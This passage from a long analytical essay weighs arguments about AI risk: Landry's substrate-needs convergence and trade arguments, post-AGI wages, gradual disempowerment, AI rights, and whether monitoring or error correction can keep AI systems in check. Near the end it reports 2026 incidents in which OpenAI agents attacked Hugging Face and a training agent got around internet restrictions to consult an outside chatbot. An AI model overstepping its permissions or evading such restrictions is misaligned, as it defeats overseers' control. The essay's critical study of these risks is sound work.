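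Trivedi and colleagues argue that training agents to predict the reactions is not enough, because a new system creates situations with no historical record, others may adapt to the predictions themselves, and there are too many possible combinations. This is a good argument against perfect prediction, but a firm may not need perfect prediction. The bakery's manager could have guessed that the mill would object to having every lorry leave on Friday. The work of Perdomo and colleagues implies that retraining on newer data can also shrink the gap if reactions are mild enough. Trivedi and colleagues accept that the gap may stay small for weak systems, but expect it to grow with capability because stronger systems give others more reason to adapt. That is plausible, but they offer no measurements of it.

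They do propose a better way to measure, called dynamic evaluation, in which the other participants in a test change their behaviour in response to the agent. A developer would test the bakery's agent against simulated mills that can end a discount, and compare the result with its score on last year's records. The difference would estimate the endogenous part. The estimate would depend on how realistically the mills reacted, which is hard to check before the agent goes into use.

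### AGI as a shock from within

Sornette, who had earlier measured feedback in the stock market, later applied the same distinction to AI. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue that AGI would be an endogenous shock to civilisation. People would build it from human data for human purposes, and it would mainly amplify existing conflicts, such as those between economic growth and the environment. A government that had to respond within days would still experience it as an exogenous shock. Both descriptions can be right, depending on where one draws the boundary of the system.

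Sornette and colleagues argue that societies have survived with contradictory goals because decisions took time and most failures stayed local, and that AGI would remove these buffers by speeding up decisions and linking parts of society more tightly. As evidence, they cite the flash crash, the financial crisis of 2007–08, the supply failures of the COVID-19 pandemic and a Soviet false alarm of a nuclear attack in 1983.

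These cases show that fast, tightly linked systems can fail suddenly, but applying them to AGI is an analogy. Sornette and colleagues don't fit a model to data on AI or estimate a branching ratio, and the four cases differ greatly in speed and cause. They also picked failures, so we can't tell from these cases how often faster systems work well. They acknowledge that amplification can stabilise things, for instance when many rivals gain the same tool and none gets ahead, but they expect that in complex economies a few actors will exploit new possibilities first.

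Landry sees the danger in machinery whose needs conflict with those of people, while Sornette and colleagues see it in people's own conflicts, running faster. Although they consider the danger endogenous, they mostly recommend outside limits on AI, such as compulsory delays, multi-step approval for irreversible decisions, and caps on how fast firms may roll systems out. Stock exchanges halt trading with circuit breakers for a similar purpose. Trivedi and colleagues point out that cryptocurrency markets lack circuit breakers, and that trading programs there push each other faster and further as a result.

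The branching model gives a rough idea of what such limits could do. If *n* is 0.99 and an approval rule blocks one in ten triggered events, *n* falls to 0.891 and the total falls from 10,000 events an hour to about 920. If *n* were 1.1, the same rule would lower it to 0.99, and chains that might have run forever would die out. A delay without any blocking leaves *n* unchanged, so the same number of events eventually follow, but people have more time to step in. These values are also assumed, and *n* would rise again if the agents found a way around the rule.

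## Whether markets and law can keep AI tied to human needs

The delays and approval rules that Sornette and colleagues recommend need people who can enforce them, but markets already limit AI systems without anyone planning it. A mill's AI agent sells flour because bakeries pay for it, and bakeries pay because people eat bread. If the agent stopped supplying bakeries, the mill would run out of money. Landry argues that AI systems will stop depending on human demand in this way, and that no other outside limit can replace it.

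### Landry's argument from trade

Landry makes the case in a dialogue called *No People as Pets*. In the lay summary, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, the argument goes like this:

1. Self-maintaining machines need physical conditions that would kill people, so people could survive only behind a barrier.
2. Only the machines could maintain the barrier, and it would have to stay perfect forever.
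3. The machines will maintain it only if they get something of value from people in return.
4. People trade physical labour, intelligence and reproduction, and every other market derives from these.
5. Advanced machines need none of them from people. They are stronger, they think at least as well, and they reproduce in factories.
6. The machines therefore have no reason to preserve the conditions people live in.

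The barrier probably does not need to be perfect, even if the machines' needs do conflict with ours. Chip factories already keep furnaces and poisonous gases away from their neighbours, and people have survived the occasional leak. Landry requires perfection because he assumes that anything that got through would multiply until it had consumed all living things, so no gap could be repaired in time.

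The list of things people trade leaves out ownership. The bakery's landlord collects rent without working, and people who own land, mines and power stations would have something to sell to machines. Landry could answer that ownership is worth little without courts and police, and that machines might come to do the work of both. The argument would then depend on whether property law survives, which can't be determined from a list of markets.

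Linda Linsefors, an AI safety researcher, objected to the idea that machines would help people only in exchange for something. Parents, for example, feed babies who give them nothing in return. In her view the argument shows only that people would be of no use to the AI, which restates the usual alignment problem that an AI won't care about people unless its developers make it care. To show that AI can't be safe, Landry would have to show that developers can't build a system that values people for their own sake. Linsefors also questioned the summary's definition of AGI as a machine with no limits on its decisions, because she saw no strong reason why anyone would have to build one like that.

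Landry replied that an agent needs energy to act on any value, so its values ultimately depend on its metabolism, his term for how it gets energy and materials from its surroundings. He argued that agents with similar metabolisms will become more aligned over time, while those with different metabolisms will become less aligned. He called this "the general theory of alignment convergence".

He offered no evidence for it, and familiar cases don't fit it well. People share most of their biochemistry with cattle and eat them, while they protect giant sequoias, which live on sunlight and carbon dioxide. The reply is more persuasive as a claim about selection. If machines compete for energy, those that spend some of it on people may be outcompeted by those that don't, whatever values they started with.

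### What a person's work would be worth

Machines could be better than people at every task and still gain from hiring them. Suppose a machine designs chips 1,000 times as fast as a person but stacks bread only 10 times as fast. An hour of human stacking frees six minutes of the machine's time to design chips. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in stacking bread, because the machine gives up more valuable work to do it. So Landry's conclusion that no exchange is possible doesn't follow from machines being better at everything.

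Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living, though. If the machine rents for $1 an hour, nobody will pay a person more than 10 cents an hour to stack bread, or 80 cents for an eight-hour day. If food costs $3 a day, the worker starves even though both sides gain from the trade.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist on an advisory council for Anthropic, works out what wages would be if computers could do all useful work, given enough computing power. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Growing food and producing energy are probably bottlenecks, and live performance may be supplementary. He finds that machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If machines baked bread but only people delivered it, deliveries would soon hold back the bakeries, and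 it would become profitable to automate some deliveries too.

In the simplest version, with one kind of worker and only bottleneck work, total output is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *cH*)

*Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the number of workers, and *c* is the computing power needed to replace one worker in the task hardest for machines. Each worker earns *Ac*, the value of the computing power he or she saves, where *A* is the output from one unit of computing power. Labour's share of all income is *cH* / (*Q* + *cH*). If *cH* and *Q* are both 100, workers get half. If *Q* grows to 9,900, they get 1%, although each of them still earns the same wage.

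Restrepo quotes figures that allow a rough estimate of how far away that is. All the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would therefore perform between 8,000 and 8 million times as many operations as the computers. If computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate implied by Todd's figures for chip production, it would close the gap in about 9 to 17 years. The estimate for computers dates from 2023, so the gap is probably smaller now.

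Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce, so competitive employers would have to pay them at least that much. But he points out that this reasoning fails if production also needs another scarce input, such as land, because the zone would have to compete for it with AGI-based production. He thinks the damage would be limited, since AGI could help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, wages and rents together would still rise, though workers who own no land might not share in the gain.

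Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes how a shortage of factories, roads and similar capital could make wages crash. AI workers are software, so their number can grow as fast as firms can make chips and robots, but this other capital may take much longer to build. In a common textbook formula, wages are proportional to (*K*/*L*)^(1/3), where *K* is the stock of such capital and *L* is the number of workers, human and artificial. If *L* grows a hundredfold while *K* doubles, wages fall to about 27% of their old level.

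Other economists expect human work to keep its value because people will want other people to do it. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that once people have satisfied their basic needs, they care more about status, relationships and exclusivity. A growing share of their spending would then go to goods and services they value because of who provides them.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* shows that people need only a mild taste for human work to get this result. It measures a consumer's satisfaction by

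*u* = 10 × (1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

*K* now stands for the amount of goods made by machines, and *L* for the amount made by people. Machine goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human ones, but each additional machine good adds less than the last, so the price of machine goods falls as *K* grows. If *L* stays at 1, labour's share of income is about 9% when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10. Restrepo gets the opposite result because in his model enough computing power can replace any human service, even a therapist's.

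Both Imas's argument and Forethought's rely on human buyers. In a discussion on the Dwarkesh Podcast with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, one speaker pointed out that machines don't care whether a human barista makes the coffee. People would buy services from each other and goods from the machines, but the machines would buy little from people. Suppose people spend 70 cents of each dollar on each other and 30 cents on machine goods. A dollar paid to one person then creates about $3.33 of income among people (1 / (1 − 0.7)) before all of it has gone to the machine economy. People can keep making a living by serving each other only if money keeps coming back to them through wages, dividends or taxes.

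### An economy that buys from itself

In Landry's scenario for economic decoupling, companies automate customer service first, then marketing and engineering, and eventually management. Investors then let AI choose which businesses to fund, and the part of the economy that serves ordinary people's needs keeps shrinking.

One objection is that companies would run out of customers. Business Standard's *An AI-driven efficient economy could also end up eliminating all demand* describes *The AI Layoff Trap*, a March 2026 paper by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas. In the paper, each firm saves money by replacing its workers, but together the firms eliminate the wages that pay for their products, and demand eventually falls to zero. Falk and Tsoukalas think that a basic income or retraining wouldn't prevent this, and propose taxing firms for each worker they replace. If they are right about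 demand, a slump might stop automation before the machinery could run without people.

A customer doesn't have to be human. *Mathematical Analysis of Money in the Scope of Austerity* (2013) considers a factory robot that is a consumer because it needs parts. Sharma (2026) modeled this possibility as a closed economy in which machines produce for other machines, in answer to the zero-demand objection.

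Sharma built on a growth model by the mathematician John von Neumann. As *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* explains, the model describes a closed economy, which makes everything it needs, and is used to find how fast that economy can grow at a constant rate. Each technology turns some goods into others in fixed proportions. The maximum growth factor, *ρ*, is the largest number for which the economy can produce at least *ρ* times as much of every good as it uses up. The economy can expand if *ρ* is above 1 and has to shrink if *ρ* is below 1.

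A small example with assumed numbers shows how this can work without human customers. A robot factory uses up one robot and one unit of power to make 2.4 new robots. A power plant uses up one robot to make 1.2 units of power. The economy starts with 100 robots and 50 units of power. Half the robots and all the power go to making robots, and the other half of the robots go to making power. At the end of the period there are 120 robots and 60 units of power, so both have grown by 20% without anyone buying anything for a person.

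Now suppose there are two such economies, and the owners of one give a tenth of its output to people. That leaves 108 robots and 54 units of power, so it grows by only 8% each period. After 20 periods, the economy that reinvests everything is about 38 times its original size, and the other is about 4.7 times. The slower economy's share of their combined size has dropped from half to 11%, and after 50 periods it is about 0.5%.

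People in the slower economy receive more every period, so this alone doesn't make them poorer. They lose if the two economies bid for something whose supply can't grow, such as farmland, because the larger one can outbid them. Restrepo found the same weak point in his argument about wages.

The result also depends on one economy avoiding a cost that the other pays. If a government takes a tenth from both, both grow 1.08-fold and their shares don't change. The tax has to apply everywhere, since an economy in one untaxed country could outgrow the rest. It also can't be too high, because in this example a tax of more than a sixth of output would make the machine economy shrink.

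People might own the machines and so get richer as the machine economy grows. But owners who reinvested more would gradually hold a larger share, and people without savings might start with none. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, expect inequality to increase greatly if more income goes to owners of capital, even if many well-paid jobs remain. They compare proposals for sharing the gains. Restrepo mentions two: a universal income, and treating computing power as a public resource like land.

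If one owner or government controlled all the machines, it could spend a tenth of their output on people forever without fearing a rival. Even where there are rivals, the economy that supports people may not grow more slowly if that spending pays for work, public consent or protection from sabotage.

The example doesn't specify how long a period lasts, but if it is a year, 20% growth would be far above what economists expect soon. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% is a more reasonable expectation. Anthropic's most extreme scenario combines 15.4% growth with 12% unemployment, according to the economist Diane Coyle in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026).

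Coyle criticises such studies for asking how much AI can produce but not what the output is for, since growth reflects the satisfaction of human needs and wants. By that standard, robots that only build more robots don't add to growth. But they would still use land and electricity, and a machine economy could take these from people without producing any growth as Coyle defines it.

### States and culture

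*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the concern from markets to states and culture. It argues that these institutions have served people partly because they needed people to run them. A government that treats its citizens badly may lose tax revenue or face strikes and mutinies. If AI systems do most of the work, including the policing, and the companies that own them pay most of the tax, the government risks less by treating citizens badly. Citizens may still vote, but they have less power to make a government respect the result.

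Culture could change in a similar way. Until recently, people wrote the stories, chose which ones to pass on and argued with each other about them. AI systems can now do much of the writing and choosing, and some people talk to them for company. Ideas could then spread because they suit AI systems or the firms behind them, even if they are bad for the people who adopt them.

Kulveit and colleagues think that losses of human control in one area would worsen losses in the others. AI companies could use their wealth to lobby for favourable laws, and AI-written media could persuade voters that those laws are normal. People could lose control this way even if no AI system tried to seize it. The argument also doesn't assume that machines need a poisonous environment, so it could be right even if Landry is wrong about machines' physical needs.

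Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied on LessWrong that he doubted this would happen if developers could make each AI system do what its designers intended at little extra cost. People with such systems could ask whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. Greenblatt was more worried that a few people would use AI to take power from everyone else.

His reply applies best to a person who has a capable AI system and can act on its advice alone. The ten bakery owners could each have an honest adviser and still be unable to afford to give up purchasing agents unless the others did too. Good advisers might help them negotiate and monitor an agreement, which would considerably weaken the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. Such advisers would do less for people who have no wealth or work to bargain with.

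### Trade as a reason for peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving people and AI systems more to lose from conflict. They consider AI systems whose goals differ from ours, a situation in which each side might try to destroy or disempower the other even though both would be better off at peace.

The table gives an example with assumed values. The first number in each cell is what people get, and the second is what the AI gets.

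| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People leave AI alone** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **People attack** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each get a payoff of 1. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be harmed would do little to change this. They would give AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can, so that both sides could gain from many small trades over a long time.

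If trade adds 2 to each side's payoff in the top left cell, mutual peace is worth 4 to each, and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Trade therefore makes peace possible, but each side still needs some reason to trust the other.

This proposal works only if people will have something worth buying, which Landry denies. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. It could use each new chip to search for primes or to control a robot that repairs its servers. It might use the chips for primes and have people do the repairs, perhaps in exchange for a vaccine that it could invent with almost no effort. Salib and Goldstein expect such opportunities to last longer than most people assume, but don't claim they would last forever. They concede that people might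 be doomed if the most efficient way for the AI to get more computing power were to cover the Earth in solar panels.

In the example, peace lasts only while trade adds more than 1 for the AI. If Restrepo's model is right, people's work will be worth a shrinking fraction of what the AI already has, while the land and energy people use may become more valuable to it, so the gain from attacking could eventually exceed the gain from trade. AI systems that can copy themselves might also legally come to own nearly everything, or keep their agreements only until they were strong enough to break them. A critic of the proposal therefore suggested granting rights only to the first such systems and limiting how much they could own.

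### Pauses and laws in 2026

AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026, mostly by choice. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in the company's riskier training environments.

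In September an agent that OpenAI was training got around a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

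These decisions are some evidence against Landry's remark that people's tendency to keep such systems running becomes overwhelming, although he was talking about more advanced systems. OpenAI gave up a product launch while its rivals were still releasing models. But the companies acted after something had gone wrong, and they decided for themselves when to start again. Competition had already weakened one commitment. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it wouldn't pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) explains.

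European law gives regulators more power to act against a company's wishes. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. However, amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

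The main agreement in the United States is voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). No court can enforce it, so a company that thinks it is falling behind could ignore it with little legal risk.

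The accord and the European rules are meant to stop AI systems from doing harm. Neither sets the share of the machines' output that goes to people, and that share decides the outcome in the closed machine economy. Ordinary taxes on profits and wages already direct some of the output to people, and they are easier to collect while AI companies still need human staff and customers, and electricity from plants that people run.

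## Whether an AI system can keep its own effects in check

Taxes, courts and off switches act on AI systems from outside. If they failed, people would have to rely on limits built into the systems. Landry and Ellen argue that these built-in limits would fail too, even in a system that starts with good values and tries to keep them. Their argument rests on substrate-needs convergence, a process in which selection gradually favours machinery whose side effects help it persist.

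### The argument in nine steps

Will Petillo restated the argument in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, and Ellen helped edit the text to make sure it was roughly accurate. Petillo took no position on whether the argument is true. He writes about artificial superintelligence, by which he means AI that can maintain itself and is powerful enough to shape world events. In simpler words, his steps are:

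1. No system can fully sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even a superintelligence can't foresee.
3. As a result, some of its parts will come to act in ways that favour growth more than the system intended.
4. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the original goals.
5. Preventing this takes more control than any system can have.
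6. Parts and goals that best serve the parts' own needs gradually replace the rest.
7. The physical needs of machines and of living things are incompatible.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The machinery therefore expands until it has destroyed all biological life, whatever values it started with.

Suppose machines run a chip plant and make all their own spare parts, and two versions of a program control the air conditioning. One version happens to keep the air a little drier, so the circuits near it corrode more slowly. Machines with that version last longer, and the plant copies their settings more often when it builds new ones. After many rounds, most of the plant has dry air, although no program had dry air as a goal. Landry and Ellen expect the same to happen with countless other effects, across the mines, factories and power stations that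 the machinery needs, until people can't survive.

For step 7, *The convergent dynamic we missed* gives the example of temperature. Chip makers melt silicon at more than 1,400 °C, and computers run best in extreme cold. Either extreme would kill a person. Ellen grants that a system could measure and control temperature, but she is more worried about the many conditions it wouldn't track.

But he also writes that hardware tolerates a much wider range of conditions than the human body. Such hardware could run in the conditions people need, so it isn't obvious why it would have to change the whole Earth, though it wouldn't have much reason to preserve those conditions either. Petillo points out that people who ruin their surroundings suffer for it, which gives them a reason to stop, and that self-maintaining machines would lack this reason. The needs of machines and people certainly differ,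 but neither Petillo nor Ellen shows that they are incompatible across the planet as a whole.

### Selection instead of planning

Instrumental convergence, which is better known in AI safety, is the argument that agents with very different goals will find the same intermediate steps useful. In Ellen's example, an AGI builds more computing hardware to predict the results of its plans more accurately. Here the agent chooses such steps through its own planning, so an agent that truly valued people's lives might leave people alone.

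In the dry-air example nobody plans anything, so better goals would help only if the system noticed the drier air, recognised the danger and stopped it from spreading. Petillo therefore adds to the usual requirements for safe AI that a system that is safe at first must stay safe at large scale and over a long time.

Ellen compares the process to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. Cats then eat the rats, and the parasite reproduces in the cats. A rat is far more capable than the parasite, but it doesn't notice the change in its own behaviour. Ellen thinks the comparison is wrong in one respect, because a part that helps the machinery grow would not be a parasite on it. The burden on the machinery would be the checks that people built in to protect themselves, and he expects selection to remove them.

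### Whether the control needed always exceeds the control available

Defenders and critics in the discussion under Petillo's post agreed that step 5 is the crux. If a system could keep enough control over its parts, the later steps wouldn't follow. Petillo says that proving step 5 is beyond the scope of his post, and offers an intuition instead. Gas pressure is easy to predict because the motions of the molecules average out, but the paths of three bodies orbiting each other are hard to predict far ahead because small errors grow exponentially. He suggests that a system shaping the whole world would face problems of the second kind.

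However, a controller doesn't always need a long forecast. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. After 30 days it is about a billion times as large, and extending the forecast by ten days requires measurements about 1,000 times as precise. But if a controller measures the deviation each day and removes 90% of it, each day's deviation is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 times the previous day's, so it shrinks toward zero. Spacecraft navigators similarly correct a craft's path on the way, because they can't predict it perfectly years ahead.

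Correction works only on deviations that somebody measures, and defenders of the argument say that most effects would go unmeasured. They argue that a more intelligent system has more parts, and that the number of ways the parts can interact grows much faster than the number of parts. Going from twenty parts to forty raises the number of pairs from 190 to 780, and the number of possible groups from about a million to about a trillion. A checker that has to examine every group therefore soon falls far behind.

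Engineers usually avoid having to check every possible group of parts by limiting which parts can affect each other. If each part may connect to at most four others, 40 parts have at most 80 links. These limits are imperfect, because heat, vibration and waste also pass between parts with no planned connection. Even so, the number of possible groups is a poor measure of how much checking a well-designed system needs.

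Control also doesn't have to be complete to stop selection. Suppose one part in a million has a variant that multiplies 1% faster than the others in each generation. The ratio of variant parts to ordinary ones grows 1.01-fold each time, and the variant makes up half the population after about 1,390 generations. Now add a check that removes a share *d* of the variant's copies in each generation. The ratio then changes by a factor of

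1.01 × (1 − *d*)

If *d* is 1%, the factor is 0.9999, so the variant slowly dies out even though the check misses 99% of its copies each time.

The critics' worry applies when the check can't recognise a variant at all. In the same formula, *d* is then 0 and the variant spreads as if there were no check. Ellen argues in *The convergent dynamic we missed* that error correction even helps such variants, because it removes their detectable competitors. Step 5 is true only if there is always some harmful variant that grows faster than the system can find and remove it. That is possible, but it doesn't follow from control being incomplete.

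### What Rice's theorem rules out

Landry also appeals to Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s about properties of what computer programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has the property.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a procedure could determine, for any program, whether it will ever order more than 1,000 sacks of flour. Take any program *P*, and write a new program that runs *P* without letting it order anything and then orders 5,000 sacks. The new program orders the 5,000 sacks only if *P* finishes. The procedure could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

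The theorem doesn't rule out writing a particular program and proving something about it. Suppose the bakery's agent can reach the mill only through a few lines of code that cut any order above 1,000 sacks down to 1,000. No order will then exceed 1,000 sacks, however complicated the agent is, as long as those lines and the computer running them work. The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" but is always right when it answers "safe" or "unsafe". A cautious firm could refuse to run any program for which the checker answers "don't know".

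In a March 2023 interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 183*), Landry went much further, saying that in the general case the theorem prevents anyone from establishing even that a system will be 10% aligned for ten minutes. But the general case covers arbitrary programs, which Landry compared to a message from aliens, and nobody has to put an arbitrary program in charge of anything. The theorem also doesn't deal with probabilities, so it can't show that estimates of risk are worthless.

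Rutt, the host, objected that engineers can't guarantee a bridge will survive every earthquake either, but they can reduce the risk until the bridge is safe enough. Landry replied that engineers have good models of how a bridge responds to wind and weight, and that nobody has such a model of an AI system. His reply fairly describes present AI, but it is a point about the state of engineering and doesn't depend on Rice's theorem.

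Rutt then suggested sending a model a million test requests and measuring how often it fails. If it never fails, its true failure rate is probably below about three in a million, at least for requests like those in the test. Landry accepted the general idea but pointed out that a model's outputs can change its later inputs, as when articles about a chatbot become training data for the next version. Later requests may then no longer resemble those in the test. This argument is stronger than the one from Rice's theorem, and Perdomo and colleagues' work on performative prediction supports part of it. But their work also identifies conditions under which such loops stabilize.

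Rice's theorem does not apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but even a machine with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), argues that a safety property of a fixed, finite system is decidable in principle, but that checking it takes an impractical amount of computation in the worst case. It concludes that no universal procedure can certify the safety of every highly expressive AGI while being infallible, complete and fast enough to use. A developer could still give up completeness and build only systems that are easy to check, if such systems turn out to be useful enough.

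### Systems that rarely fail

One critic in the discussion of Petillo's post accepted that some errors are inevitable but saw no reason for them to add up to disaster. People already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by leaving a margin of safety and adding backups, so that small errors cancel out. A more intelligent system should be better at this, since designing such protections takes intelligence.

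A defender responded with the example of Boeing, one of whose aircraft lost a door panel in flight even though two earlier crashes had led to closer checks. The defender argued that control fails where nobody thought to look, for example when a distracted worker leaves out some bolts. However, nobody died in the door accident, and airlines then inspected the same panel on other aircraft. The case shows that checks miss things, but not that the misses accumulate until the whole system fails, which step 5 requires.

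Petillo argued that aircraft may be a poor guide because a superintelligence would manage something much larger than an aircraft and wouldn't depend on the living world as engineers do. Another reply added that an aircraft's software doesn't keep rewriting itself, while self-maintaining machinery would constantly learn new code and assemble new hardware. A test of last year's version may therefore reveal little about this year's. But a system can test each change before using it and undo any that cause trouble, as software companies do now.

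Another critic said that the argument works only with infinite time or an incompetent superintelligence, one that doesn't devote enough effort to monitoring its own effects. Petillo denied that the argument needs infinite time. He accepted "incompetent" in the sense that the system would fail at the task, but said that the task is impossible, so more effort wouldn't help. That answer assumes step 5, which was the point in dispute.

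### Copies that check each other

Computers already detect and correct many of their own errors. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, which asks whether institutions run by AGI could keep the same values for extremely long periods, explains how far error correction could go. The simplest method is to do each calculation several times on separate hardware and take the most common answer. If each machine is wrong once in 1,000 steps, the majority vote of three machines is wrong only about three times in a million. The error rate falls exponentially as machines are added, so the extra hardware needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a million steps to a trillion roughly doubles it.

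Voting helps only if the machines are reliable enough. If each of three machines were wrong 60% of the time, the majority would be wrong about 65% of the time. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has worked with Landry on a formal version of his argument, said on a Future of Life Institute podcast that below a certain error threshold, people can combine unreliable processes into a much more reliable one. He said he believes something like this might happen with AI.

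A critic of Ellen's post proposed applying this to a whole AI system. A large population of copies would repeatedly compare their complete software and switch off any copy that had changed. Suppose ten checks each miss one error in 1,000. If the checks are independent, all ten miss the same error with a probability of

(1/1,000)¹⁰ = 1/10³⁰

Even with a trillion errors a year, one would get through about once in a billion billion years. But suppose one error in a million falls into a blind spot that all ten checks share. Then about a million of the trillion errors get through every year, and adding more checks of the same kind doesn't reduce that number.

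Whether checks share blind spots depends on the type of error. Cosmic rays flip bits in different computers independently, so copies in different places will rarely have the same damage. Forethought says that independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger disturbances, and suggests protecting against those by keeping copies in many distant places. Copies of one model can still share a mistake in judgement. If ten of them all fail to see that a new coolant is poisonous, comparing their answers will not reveal the mistake.

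Ellen's main reply was that a flipped bit is easy to correct because its right value is well defined, but there is no such simple standard for a neural network's false beliefs or for the combined effects of a fully automated industry. In the discussion of *The Control Problem*, he described error correction as a narrow form of selection and asked whether it could counteract the selection of harmful behaviour.

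The two sides are partly talking about different things. Error correction protects what a system stores, but a machine running a perfectly preserved program can still release waste heat into a river. Selection, however, needs differences that pass from one generation of parts to the next. If every part is an exact copy of an approved design, all the parts have the same side effects, so those with helpful ones can't become more common. The machinery may still do harm, but selection won't increase that harm.

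Ellen argues that self-maintaining machinery can't stay the same because it has to learn code from its surroundings, replace hardware and connect old parts in new ways. Each of these creates differences even when nothing is copied incorrectly. Forethought also accepts that AGI systems would need to keep learning, which could change their goals over long periods. One possible safeguard is storing complete AI minds that know an institution's values in detail, so that others can consult them about new cases. A stored mind, which doesn't change, could then judge proposed changes, although it might misjudge a situation unlike any it was built for.

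### Design, selection and Landry's 500 years

The critic of Ellen's post also argued that deliberate design works much faster than selection, so a superintelligence could steer the world where it wanted before selection had much effect. Ellen replied that selection is more thorough, because it acts on every physical effect that matters for survival, while a designer deals only with the effects they have thought of. For example, people designed the camera far faster than evolution produced the eye, but a camera doesn't heal or clean itself.

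Both have happened in medicine. Bacteria have evolved resistance to many antibiotics, which supports Ellen. Smallpox disappeared because people vaccinated faster than the virus could spread or adapt, which supports his critic. Neither case settles what would happen inside machinery that one system designs and can inspect, but they suggest that the outcome depends on the details rather than a general rule.

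Landry's estimate of less than 500 years assumes that selection works far faster in machinery than in living things. Life took about 3.7 billion years to get from its origin to humans, who are now causing a mass extinction themselves. *The convergent dynamic we missed* gives four reasons why machinery would be faster:

- It would start with working software and factories, while the first living things had to start from nothing.
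- Standard hardware lets code spread without moving much matter.
- Machines can make new parts in days to months, while people take decades to raise children.
- The Earth is much further from the conditions that machinery needs than from those that people need, so machinery would change it more.

These are reasons to expect a process faster than biological evolution, but they don't establish the figure of 500 years. If a generation of parts lasts a month, 500 years contain 6,000 generations. A variant that multiplies 1% faster per generation would grow from one in a million to half the population in about 116 years, while one with an advantage of only 0.1% would take about 1,150 years. Nobody has measured these advantages, since no self-maintaining machinery exists, and a variant's spread through the machinery would only begin to change the whole planet. The estimate is best treated as Landry's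 guess. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said more loosely that such harms might not appear for decades but would appear over hundreds of years.

### A system that sees the danger coming

If people can work out that an AI system will eventually become dangerous, a superintelligence should be able to as well. One that cared about people could then change course. Ellen's critic suggested that it might move its factories to planets where nobody lives, rebuild itself from biological material, or copy human minds into computers before the Earth became uninhabitable. As a last resort, it could spend some years warning people and then shut itself down. The critic stressed that a single workable escape would defeat the argument.

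Ellen rejected the proposals that he discussed. He said that a system rebuilt from living material would no longer be artificial, so the argument wouldn't apply to it, and he doubted that it would have the same abilities. He also said that minds copied from imperfect brain scans wouldn't be human. His main objection was that the critic assumed an aligned AGI, when the argument concludes that no AGI can stay aligned.

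The first of these replies is a partial concession, because people might survive if a superintelligence could replace its dangerous hardware with something closer to living tissue, whatever the result is called. A system could also avoid the problem earlier by never becoming self-maintaining. If it left some essential repairs to people, it would still have a reason to protect the conditions they live in.

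A reader commenting on Petillo's post compared an aligned superintelligence to a villager who learns that a werewolf's bite will soon make him kill his neighbours. The reader argued that a villager who loved them would kill himself first. Landry called this argument circular because it assumes that the system can protect people. He added that a system that found alignment impossible might give up on it and pursue another goal.

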